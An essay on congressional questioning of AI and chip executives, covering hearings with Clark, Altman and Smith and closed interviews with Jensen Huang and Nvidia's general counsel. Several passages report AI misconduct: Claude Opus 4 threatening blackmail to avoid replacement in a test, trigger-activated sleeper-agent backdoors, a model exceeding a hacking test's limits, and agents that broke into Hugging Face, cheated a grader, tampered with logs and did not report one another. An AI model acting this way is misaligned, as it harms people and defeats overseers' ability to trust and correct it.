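At the June 2025 hearing, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about two of Anthropic's published experiments. Clark had described the first in his opening remarks. Anthropic had set up Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests.

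Dunn had read about the test in Clark's newsletter. He wasn't sure at first whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, but he understood the test and stressed that it was an experiment. He was troubled that Claude had apparently not tried to check whether the damaging information was true. He wondered whether his own computer could use his banking data against him. "Should I be worried," he asked, "and if not, why not?"

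Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research, publish it openly and increasingly work on it with the government. He suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour and making sure that American companies kept publishing. He said Dunn would hear about the behaviour if it occurred in leading American models, but not if it occurred in Chinese ones.

Dunn asked whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", behaving one way for six months and then another. Clark said yes, citing Anthropic research showing that someone could build an AI system that seemed fine until a trigger word or phrase made it do something else, such as write insecure code. He said such "sleeper agents" were very hard to find and estimated that checking one model would take an Anthropic team a month. He called the spread of Chinese models a potential security threat that would be very expensive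 to investigate.

"I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. He thanked Clark and asked another witness what mistakes Congress might make.

In about two minutes, Dunn got Clark to confirm that hidden behaviour was possible and hard to find, and to estimate the work needed to look for it. Clark also gave a reason for not worrying, which others could examine. The reason was poor, because publishing a test result tells people about a danger but doesn't remove it. thezvi agreed that Dunn needn't worry for the time being, but objected that Clark hadn't explained why. Clark could have made a better argument from his opening remarks, in which he said that Anthropic had provoked the blackmail in an extreme experiment and had not seen it in the real world.

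His assurance that Dunn would hear about bad behaviour in American models now looks less reliable, because OpenAI said nothing in 2026 about the German website that its agents had hijacked.

Dunn could also have asked how often Claude had resorted to blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Anthropic had published five days earlier, reported that Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test. Clark's phrase "in some scenarios" was true but didn't convey that the rate could be so high. Telling the models not to do such things had made blackmail less frequent but had not eliminated it.

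He could also have asked whether Anthropic had spent that month looking for hidden behaviour in Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. If it had, there would be a dated report to check, and an admission that it hadn't would have been news. Dunn had asked only about Chinese AI, which let Clark discuss sleeper agents as a foreign problem, although the research was American. Clark didn't mention that Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had found that standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately given models.

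A legislator's most useful second question was probably whether any law required Anthropic to publish such a test. In June 2025, no federal law did.

### Ways of not answering

Some answers are so general that they would fit a different question. Representative Ashley Hinson noted that important people at Anthropic had come from the Biden administration and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and asked how the company managed potential conflicts of interest. As quoted by thezvi, Clark said Anthropic's "simple goal" was to win the race and make technology people could rely on. He named no policy, committee or person. Hinson could have asked who at Anthropic decides when someone has a conflict.

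Witnesses also answer questions about current practice by talking about the future. When Blackburn asked Altman how OpenAI compensated artists, he said it was "working with the artists now" to find out what they wanted. A member can recognize this kind of answer by its lack of a date or an amount, and can then ask whether the company has paid any artist yet.

Changing the subject is harder to notice, particularly when the new subject is close to the old one. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), the psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton played people recordings of a political debate. When a speaker answered a question about health care by talking about illegal drugs, many listeners didn't notice and couldn't remember the question afterwards. They did notice when he talked about terrorism instead. Listeners also caught the dodge more often when the question stayed on the screen during the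 answer. Committees already put up posters and charts at hearings, so they could easily display the question too.

Senator Amy Klobuchar might have benefited from asking a question with a checkable answer in May 2025. She cited a *New York Times* report that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, were getting worse. She then asked Altman what standards or metrics OpenAI used to evaluate its training data and outputs. Altman said that hallucinations were "getting much better" and that users were smart. He named no metric, and Klobuchar moved on to fake images.

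Three weeks before Altman testified, OpenAI had published hallucination rates for its newer models. On PersonQA, a test about public figures, its new o3 model hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1. Klobuchar had asked about the newer models, but Altman talked about progress since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and he may well have been right about that period. If she had read out the two percentages and asked whether they were correct, he would have had to confirm them or dispute his own company's report.

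Witnesses can also answer a different question by changing a single word. In 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI could enable a drone to select its own target. Altman replied, "I think we shouldn't allow that." Graham had asked whether AI could do this, not whether it should, so he asked again, "Well, can it be done?"

When a witness says "I will get back to you", it is hard to judge whether they really don't know the answer. Smith may not have known how many engineers worked on energy use, and a guess would have been worse. Altman said he didn't know Jukebox's usage figures and could follow up with Blackburn's office. That was also believable, because Jukebox was a little-used research project. It would be less believable for a chief executive to say they didn't know whether the company had tested its main product for a danger the committee had named in its invitation. In any of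 these cases, the member should say exactly what information is missing and ask for a date by which the witness will provide it.

The hardest evasions to catch are true answers that leave out what the member most wanted to know. Senator John Hickenlooper asked Smith how Microsoft checked its Copilot assistant before release, and which independent reviewers it brought in besides its own product developers. Smith described OpenAI's internal process, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board, a second board inside Microsoft, and "red teams" that attack the product to find weaknesses. He didn't identify any reviewer from outside the two companies, but Hickenlooper replied, "Good. I like that."

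Hickenlooper then asked Altman whether voluntary independent evaluations could help. Altman said external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, but he didn't name any either. A member can catch such an answer by writing down the key word of the question beforehand (here, "independent") and checking whether anything in the reply fits it. Claiming not to remember, as Jensen Huang did in December 2026, is a separate problem, because the member can't tell what the witness has left out.

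### Altman's answer about equity

Near the end of his turn in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," Altman replied, according to Hendrix. Kennedy was surprised and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

Altman was under oath, and he held no shares directly. But the following month, OpenAI said on its web page about its structure that he had an indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. In December 2024, Altman told The Free Press that he still had a tiny interest through that fund and had once had another through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia.

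He has a reasonable defence. The amounts were apparently small, OpenAI disclosed the Y Combinator interest within weeks, and people who say they have no equity in a company often mean that nobody has given them shares. Kennedy hadn't asked about equity. As with Samuel Bronston's answer about Swiss bank accounts, a perjury case would be very hard to build on this one, and nobody seems to have tried. But senators were deciding how far to trust a man who was asking them to regulate his own company, and he had left them with the impression that he had no financial stake in its success.

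Altman's larger omission was his stakes in other companies. He had invested $375 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, in 2021. Six days before the hearing, Helion had announced that it would sell electricity to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman could therefore gain from the growth of AI without owning any shares in OpenAI.

In May 2025, senators had another chance to ask Altman what he owned, but nobody did. He mentioned "companies like Helion" in his opening remarks. He then told senators that he couldn't think of a more important long-term investment for the country than energy, and that he hoped advanced nuclear power would provide more of it. Senator Maria Cantwell brought up Microsoft's contract with Helion, a fusion company in her home state.

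The House Oversight Committee (2026) asked about conflicts of interest in a letter on 8 May 2026, about three years after Altman's answer to Kennedy. James Comer, its Republican chairman, cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Comer also cited evidence from a lawsuit that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. According to press reports cited in the letter, OpenAI's earlier board asked Altman to step down in 2023 partly because it knew so little about his investments.

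Comer wanted a briefing from an officer who oversaw OpenAI's audit committee, which the company had set up to review such conflicts. He also asked for all documents about that committee since 2015, and all the company's conflict-of-interest policies, by 22 May. The letter doesn't mention Altman's testimony or his equity in OpenAI, and it doesn't accuse him of misleading Congress.

OpenAI has responded to such concerns by saying that Altman stays out of decisions in which he has an interest. When it announced a partnership with Reddit in 2024, it disclosed that Altman owned Reddit shares and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, told the *Wall Street Journal* that year that Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments.

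That defence can be checked, because board minutes show who took part in a decision. Comer's request could produce those minutes, but it would also bring in ten years of emails about policies. He could have asked for a list of every company that Altman has an interest in and that has done business or discussed a deal with OpenAI, with the date Altman withdrew from each discussion.

Kennedy could have got much of this in 2023 by also asking, "Do you, or any fund or trust you have money in, own part of OpenAI or of any company that deals with it?" If OpenAI goes public, it will have to answer much of that question in its filings, because American securities rules require companies to disclose their executives' shareholdings and significant deals with businesses in which those executives have an interest.

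### Why members make speeches

Members of Congress often make speeches at hearings even when they know the speeches won't get information out of a witness. Ju Yeon Park, a political scientist, studied this in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), using the transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. Park defines grandstanding as using a hearing to send a political message instead of gathering information. People recruited online judged a sample of members' statements, and a model trained on their judgments scored every statement for grandstanding.

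Park found that members grandstand more when they have less power to make law. Minority-party members grandstanded more when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and members who weren't chairs did so more on powerful committees. Grandstanding was also more common on committees covering subjects where the president takes the lead, such as foreign affairs and national security.

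Most of this applied to Democrats at AI hearings in 2025 and 2026, and much of it to the House committee on China, which can't send bills to the floor. But Krishnamoorthi, a minority member of that committee, got Clark to confirm the result of the Kyle experiment. Krishnamoorthi also spent part of his time asking Clark to endorse his bill to bar the government from using Chinese AI. Clark said the bill sounded sensible but that Anthropic would want to read the details.

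In later research, published in 2023, Park found that members who grandstanded more during one Congress won a larger share of the vote at the next election. If that is right, asking members to stop for the good of the inquiry probably won't work. Speeches also have some value, because they tell voters what their representatives think, and an executive who hears the same complaint from both parties may take it as a warning.

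Members can also use questions to make a point with facts they already know. In June 2025, Representative Ritchie Torres asked Clark what percentage of new American generating capacity came from clean energy. Clark didn't know. "It is 90 percent," said Torres, who wanted to defend tax credits for clean energy. A month earlier, Senator Bernie Moreno had used the same figure to ask whether it was "outrageous" that so little new capacity came from gas.

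Some senators wanted investment from the companies they were questioning. At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt asked Altman for more investment in St. Louis, Senator John Curtis asked what would make Utah attractive for a big data centre, and Senator Dan Sullivan invited all the companies to Alaska. A senator who hopes OpenAI will build in his state has a good reason not to embarrass its chief executive. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers that day as "largely friendly and deferential", and thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk in the session.

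### What preparation, time and lawyers change

There seems to be no controlled research on whether staff preparation, longer turns or professional questioning gets better answers from executives, so the evidence comes from individual hearings.

A checkable question can take little preparation. Krishnamoorthi's staff asked Claude and DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia. Claude refused and DeepSeek agreed, and he showed the committee both replies on posters. Anyone could have repeated the test that afternoon. The test would have been stronger if the posters had included the date, the exact version of each model and the number of attempts, because a chatbot can refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

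Krishnamoorthi's staff had also kept track of what Clark said in private. Krishnamoorthi asked whether Claude could read a year of someone's diary and work out what the person had left out. Clark said it sometimes could. Krishnamoorthi then said he knew this because Clark had told the committee at an earlier meeting about trying it with his own diary after the birth of his child. A member can ask about something said in an unrecorded meeting to get it into the official record, as long as the company didn't share it in confidence.

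Financial investigators have taken preparation much further. Before Goldman Sachs executives testified in April 2010, staff of Carl Levin's Senate subcommittee had spent more than a year collecting the bank's documents. Levin could therefore read the witnesses a colleague's email that called an investment Goldman had sold to clients "one shitty deal", and ask them about it repeatedly. The hearing lasted most of the day, which gave him hours to do this. A committee questioning AI executives would need internal messages to do the same, and companies rarely hand those over without a subpoena.

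Senators had seven minutes each in May 2023, and Ossoff used his to return to questions that Altman had tried to deflect. When Altman said that privacy law was outside his expertise, Ossoff replied, "I'd still like you to weigh in," and Altman said users should be able to opt out of companies using their data. But more time doesn't help if a member spends it talking. Blackburn used much of her seven minutes to talk about Nashville and Garth Brooks, and left her detailed privacy questions for a second round.

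The best-known recent case for letting a lawyer ask the questions is the House Judiciary Committee's hearing in September 2019 with Corey Lewandowski, President Trump's former campaign manager. Lewandowski stalled and mocked the members for hours. Then Barry Berke, a lawyer working for the Democrats, had 30 uninterrupted minutes to question him. Berke played television interviews in which Lewandowski had contradicted what he told investigators, and stayed on the subject until Lewandowski said he had "no obligation to be honest with the media".

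A lawyer who has to stop every five minutes loses that advantage. In 2018, Senate Republicans hired a prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, to question Christine Blasey Ford about her accusation against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh. Mitchell had to alternate with Democratic senators, and she said during the hearing that no study recommended interviewing a victim of trauma in five-minute pieces.

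House rules allow staff to question witnesses. At an AI hearing, the staff questioner might be an engineer instead of a lawyer, since someone who has run evaluations would notice at once that "we test extensively" leaves out the results. Members would give up some time on camera, which Park's research suggests they value. A committee could limit that loss by giving staff the first half hour, so that members could follow up on the answers in their own turns.

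### Three questions rewritten

Blumenthal's question about Altman's biggest nightmare let him choose any fear and describe it as vaguely as he liked. Blumenthal could have asked, "If a test showed that your next model could copy itself onto other computers, would you release it, and who at OpenAI would decide?" Altman couldn't have dismissed this as science fiction, because he told Kennedy at the same hearing that the government should require tests for that ability. His answer would have given senators a rule and a name to compare with OpenAI's later releases. Or they might have learned that OpenAI had no rule yet, since it didn't publish the first version of its safety framework until seven months later.

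In May 2025, Moreno asked Altman to commit to having OpenAI's teams "work with our teams" on protecting children. Altman said he would be delighted, and Moreno thanked him for the commitment, which was so vague that a single phone call could have fulfilled it. Altman had just said that OpenAI would apply tighter rules to children if it could identify them with certainty. Moreno could have followed up by asking, "How many of your users do you think are under 18, how did you work that out, and on what date will the tighter rules start?"

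This is three questions in one, but they are short, and Altman would have found it awkward to skip one. Parents could have checked the date by opening an account for a child. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. If Altman had given a date in May, senators would have known whether OpenAI was following its own plan or reacting to the lawsuit.

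Fetterman's question was the vaguest of the three. He told Altman that some people were worried about AI and asked, "what about the singularity?" Altman said he was excited but cautious, and felt small next to the singularity. He added that some people use the word for the point when AI tools start helping to create the next generation of tools. That can be measured, at least roughly, so Fetterman could have asked, "What share of the code that OpenAI's researchers added last month did AI write, and what was that share a year ago?"

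The share of code written by AI is a crude measure, because AI could write nearly all of the code while people still made every important decision. But OpenAI could look up the figure, an employee or an auditor could confirm it, and a committee could ask for it every year.

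## Long closed interviews: Jensen Huang's testimony of December 2026

A committee that wants more than five minutes with an executive can hold a transcribed interview, which may last all day. On 1 December 2026, two House committees spent nearly 12 hours asking Jensen Huang whether Nvidia's advanced AI chips had reached China despite American export controls, and what the company had known about it. Huang had turned down a public Senate hearing in June. In December 2025, according to The National (2025), he had met privately with members of the Senate Banking Committee to argue against tighter limits on chip sales to China.

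### Why lawmakers treat chip smuggling as an AI risk

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The US government limits which chips China can buy, hoping to hold back the Chinese military and Chinese AI companies. It has sometimes relaxed the limits. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, one of Nvidia's older chips.

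Senators warned about Chinese access to American AI technology when Huang testified on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, spoke of a "race to control machine intelligence" and cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren said she had never come across an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. In January, Pottinger (2026) had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, that the United States should not sell advanced AI chips to China at all.

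Smuggling is worse than a bad export policy in one respect. The government can attach conditions to a sale it licenses and ask for inspections, but it can do neither for a smuggled chip that it thinks is in Malaysia.

Outsiders rarely know which chips trained a particular Chinese model. In July, the White House's top science official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi model, and said it had probably used Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Even if Moonshot did use Nvidia chips, it could have bought permitted ones or rented computing power abroad.

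The House inquiry therefore concentrated on one customer, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Federal investigators are examining whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the links, and he says he never thought she was a spy. The relationship matters because Nvidia had to decide whether to trust Megaspeed. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 23 November, and the board reinstated him within about a week.

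### What Huang said about Megaspeed

Huang faced four lawmakers, the chairman and the senior Democrat of each of the two committees. In his opening statement, he said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The lawmakers then asked what he knew about the company.

That evening, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) listed five basic facts that he had not known or recalled. In the full transcript, released on 4 December, he partly answered one of these points by putting sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars", according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (2026). The last row of the table comes from Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told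 Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

| Question about Megaspeed | Huang's answer on 1 December | Where else a committee could look |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips did Nvidia sell it? | Did not know or recall | Nvidia's sales and shipping records |
| How much were the sales worth? | "A few billion dollars" | Nvidia's accounts |
| Did it have subsidiaries? | Did not know or recall | Company registers; Nvidia's customer file |
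| What checks did Nvidia make on it? | Did not know or recall the details | Reports of site visits; the general counsel |
| Why did Nvidia stop selling to it? | Did not know | The general counsel, who ordered a block |
| When did he learn that Nvidia had stopped? | "Quite a bit later" | Messages between him and the general counsel |

Huang said that Nvidia's site visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence of smuggling, according to NPR. The next day, the committees heard that Nvidia staff had been unable to complete a check at a site in Malaysia. Finding nothing wrong is weak evidence if inspectors can't finish counting the equipment.

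Besides the 138 uses of "I do not recall", the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 122 uses of "I don't know", so the two phrases together average about one per page of the 253-page transcript. A witness who doesn't recall something may once have known it, and a document might remind them, but a witness who never knew it can only tell the committee whom to ask. The totals don't separate questions about chips from questions about Huang's private life.

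### The same question in public

Huang was also under oath at the Senate Banking Committee, so an oath can't explain any difference between his answers in the two settings. His answers differed most clearly on smuggling.

In 2025, when he was not under oath, Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December, the House questioners asked him repeatedly whether he stood by that. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny them, but he wouldn't say whether his earlier statement had been wrong, and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. Two days later he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman reported. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement that people had smuggled the company's advanced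 chips to China. It was his first in public, but he had nearly acknowledged the smuggling to the House questioners.

The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the change. The House committees wanted him to disown an old statement, while he could tell Scott what he believed now without mentioning 2025. He had good reason to avoid the subject. *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) reports that senators accused him of misleading investors. A shareholder's lawyer would want an admission that the 2025 statement was false. The cameras may also have influenced him, because a refusal on live television looks worse than one on page 15 of a transcript. He had also had two days to see how badly his first answer had been received.

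His other main answers hardly changed between the two settings. He said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and he blamed a complicated supply chain. Other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers, which then go to data centres and cloud services, and he told the House that there were "too many points of leakages" along the way. That description of the problem is fair, but it is also a reason for Nvidia to know its largest customers well.

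Huang gave a plainer answer on smuggling at the much shorter public hearing, but it was a poor place to question him in detail about Megaspeed's subsidiaries. About two dozen senators sit on the committee, and some used their time to condemn him. Warren said in her opening statement that he had "repeatedly lied".

### Could he really not have known?

The two Republican chairmen, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, accused Huang of "willful blindness". They said he had 27 days to prepare and still couldn't recall key details of the business he had built. Mast told reporters he couldn't imagine that Huang didn't know who his clients were (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) also described him as largely evasive.

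Huang said that others handled these matters. He testified repeatedly that his general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance, checking customers and dealing with government agencies. Sixty people report directly to Huang. Nvidia took in more than $200 billion in its last full financial year, so "a few billion dollars" from Megaspeed would have been a small part of its sales. He may also have been following the usual legal advice not to guess under oath. For up to a week of those 27 days, he wasn't the chief executive.

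These are good reasons for not knowing how many chips Megaspeed bought or what its subsidiaries were called. They are much weaker reasons for not knowing why Nvidia stopped selling to it. By December, Huang knew that federal investigators were looking at Megaspeed and that the committees would ask about it, and he could have found out from Teter. His lawyers may have told him not to, since two witnesses who compare notes just before testifying can look as if they are agreeing on a story. But if so, he could have told the committees, and they would have known that his ignorance was deliberate.

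Huang also weakened his case when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked why Nvidia had no succession plan. Huang said that he brought something special to the company, including a deep understanding of the industry and of how Nvidia works. That claim is hard to reconcile with his leaving the details of a multibillion-dollar customer to the lawyer.

None of this proves that he lied. A busy man could have forgotten many of these things, so the committees needed someone else who had been there.

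### What the general counsel remembered

Teter answered questions under oath for nine hours on 2 December. His 183-page transcript, released on 7 December, is more useful than Huang's on several points. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, after an Nvidia team went to inspect equipment in Malaysia. The team heard that the Malaysian authorities were conducting their own inspection and wanted everything left in place.

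Teter said he had told Huang about the block "right away", whereas Huang had said that he learned of it "quite a bit later". Inquisitr quoted Teter as saying, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Mast told reporters that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's chief lawyer 'didn't know what Jensen Huang was thinking', transcript reveals*, reports that Teter and Huang differed on several occasions. Nvidia, however, said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's.

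The two accounts of the block may be easier to reconcile than Mast suggested. According to two government departments, Commerce and Justice, Nvidia had already added the company to its no-sell list by the end of June 2025, about four months before the block Teter remembers. If someone else at Nvidia made the June decision, Huang could have learned of it late and of the October one promptly. This is only a guess at how both men could be telling the truth, and Teter couldn't recall a block in June.

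The date affects Jensen Huang's credibility, and it also determines how long Nvidia could have kept selling to Megaspeed after American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and questioned Alice Huang in June. If Nvidia didn't block Megaspeed until October, sales could have continued for four months. A dated entry from the no-sell list would show when the block began, and one person at Nvidia could find it in a few minutes.

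Teter also talked about risks that Huang had said little about. He knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where the H200 chips had ended up, although the company had shipped only a fairly small number. According to Evans, he was familiar with reports that the Chinese military wanted the company's chips but had seen little sign that it used them on a large scale. Huang had said he wasn't aware that the Chinese military used them at all. Teter said that a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out licence terms, and that he had consulted prospective buyers about them, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

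Teter also couldn't recall some details, including whether the H200 licences required follow-up inspections, which the company's chief lawyer might be expected to know. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), the chairmen praised his candour and said they were left with more questions.

### Getting past "I do not recall"

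One questioner lost patience with Huang and asked, "Mr. Huang, do you have a memory disorder?" He replied, "I don't believe so," according to Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026). The exchange made headlines but gave the committees no information.

The questioners did better when they asked whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his devices. He first said, "I do not believe so." A questioner then described a specific situation in which she could have had access, and he said he believed that had happened in Shanghai in 2024. He also said that he kept nonpublic information about Nvidia on his devices. People often can't answer a general question about "access" or "due diligence" but can remember a place, a trip or a meeting, so asking again in those terms is worthwhile.

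Members can ask about numbers the same way. A witness who can't say how much a customer spent can usually say whether it was nearer to a hundred million dollars or ten billion. Huang's "few billion" is precise enough to compare with the accounts. If a witness still can't answer, members can ask whether he ever knew, who would know now, and which document would show it. They can then ask him to look it up and reply in writing by a fixed date.

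Long closed interviews work better if the committee gets documents first. The highlights the two committees published don't quote any internal Nvidia documents. Moolenaar asked Teter whether he was surprised that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than the company did, which suggests that the questioners relied heavily on press reports, though they may have had more material than the committees published. Even a short request for Megaspeed's monthly purchases, the site-visit reports and the dated entries on the no-sell list would have covered most of the facts that Huang couldn't supply.

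Documents are especially important when a witness deletes his own records. Huang told the House that he routinely deletes his messages, and he couldn't recall whether he had deleted those he exchanged with Trump. At the Senate hearing, Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant records. A committee should include that demand in its first letter, before anyone has a reason to delete anything. It can also ask the people the witness communicated with. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

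The House committees were right to interview Teter, but they did it in the wrong order. Because Huang went first, nobody could ask him why his account of the October block differed from Teter's. The senators who questioned Huang on 3 December had neither transcript. Interviewing an executive before his subordinate does prevent him from adjusting his story to fit the subordinate's. A second, shorter session with Huang after Teter's would have kept that advantage and let the committees ask him about the contradiction.

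More junior employees, such as the people who went to Malaysia, may know still more than the general counsel, but they may be afraid to speak in front of their employer. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024) transcript of an interview with a naval officer, Jean-Paul Chretien, lists lawyers and officials from several parts of the Defense Department among those attending. In contrast, the House Oversight Committee (2024) transcript of an interview with the businessman Mervyn Yan lists two lawyers of his own. House rules for depositions generally keep out lawyers for anyone except the witness, and a committee that wants to hear from Nvidia's inspectors could ask for the same arrangement in an interview.

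Huang's testimony gives other executives a reason to say they don't recall. His most damaging answer about Megaspeed was one of his few definite ones, that he had learned of the block "quite a bit later". If he had said he didn't recall, Teter could not have contradicted him. Committees can make that tactic less attractive by reporting what colleagues said and documents show wherever a witness's memory fails, so that a chief executive who forgets has to accept someone else's version.

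### What the format costs

Interviewing the two witnesses took about 21 hours. Few committees could do that for every AI company they are interested in, and most members of these two committees never got to ask Huang anything. The interviews produced 436 pages of transcript, which hardly any voter will read. NPR found that much of Huang's transcript was already familiar when it came out, partly because members had described the interview to reporters that night and partly because senators had discussed similar topics in public.

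The delay let the people in the room control what the public learned about the testimony. The public had to rely on the chairmen's summary of Huang's testimony for three days, and on Mast's description of Teter's for five. The summary said that Huang didn't know or recall how much revenue Nvidia had earned from Megaspeed, but left out his estimate of a few billion dollars. A reader would want to know about that estimate, though the chairmen could reply that it wasn't an exact figure.

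Publishing the whole transcript, with only sensitive details removed, lets readers catch such things. The Select Committee on the CCP captioned the extracts it chose, and wrote in one caption that an answer of Huang's "shows no concern for human rights". He had said he would sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if it were legal, so many readers will agree, but they should judge that for themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) is just as critical of him, but it gives page and line numbers for 12 of its 13 highlights, so anyone who doubts the committee's description can look up what he said.

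## Checking company claims against outside witnesses and independent tests

Tim Teter's testimony was useful because he had lived through the same events as Jensen Huang and remembered some of them differently. Committees rarely get two such witnesses from an AI developer, so they mostly have to compare an executive's claims with what outsiders say. In 2026, outsiders publicly told Congress more about how AI agents behave than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did. But much of what they knew came from access the companies granted and could withdraw, so a committee should ask about the terms of that access before relying on their findings.

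### What each kind of witness can know

| Witness | Can know | Usually can't know | Interests and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee | How the company made decisions and who raised concerns | What happened after they left | May hold shares or a grudge; may have signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Independent evaluator | How a model behaved, sometimes from internal records | Whatever the company left out of the data | Needs the company's goodwill to get access again |
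| Government tester | How a model performed in official tests | How the company trains its models and uses them internally | May have agreed to keep company secrets |
| Academic | The law, or the published science | Unpublished models and incidents | May take research money from industry |

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the departing staff, refused. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the policy, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. An agreement with an employer is not generally a valid reason to defy a congressional subpoena, so a witness worried about breaking such an agreement may want to be subpoenaed.

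Government testers can publish findings that a company might prefer to announce itself or keep private. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* in October 2026. The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, which was then its normal practice but no longer is. It had an embarrassing decision of its own to explain, so a committee questioning a government tester should ask about the test as well as the model.

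Outside witnesses can also have commercial interests. According to Legis1, Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, told a House hearing in June 2026 that only 6% of 1,500 software flaws disclosed through Anthropic's model had been fixed. He also presented his own data, in which 13% of the code changes made by AI agents contained vulnerabilities. A committee could check the first figure with Anthropic and the people who maintain the software, but to check the second it would need to see how Cable had counted.

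In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied whom Congress listens to, using data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. They measured how much analytical information witnesses provided, which varied by type of witness. They also found that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which outsiders they chose. A witness can sound analytical and still be wrong, so a committee can't use the measure to decide whom to believe. But the finding about partisanship is a good reason to notice who is missing from a panel.

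### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Josh Hawley's subcommittee heard five witnesses on "rogue AI" after Altman declined to appear. Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Kokotajlo testified about AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about liability, and Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos about attacks on industrial equipment.

Painter said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had developed ways to cheat on their test and then spent days trying to conceal the cheating, including by interfering with logs. Liu reported that he called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger project.

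According to Pacifici, the joint METR and Redwood report on the incident, the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader, which they wrongly thought would read the records of their work. A senator might have concluded instead that they were hiding from people at OpenAI. About 7% of the records the investigators studied contained faked commands, but the fakes they saw were all small experiments. They found only a few clear attempts to deceive humans, such as putting a harmless-sounding label on malicious code sent to Hugging Face.

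They also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human about what the others were doing. Between three and six had briefly considered it, but none had. Painter's audience would have found that useful, because it means a company can't count on one AI agent to report another.

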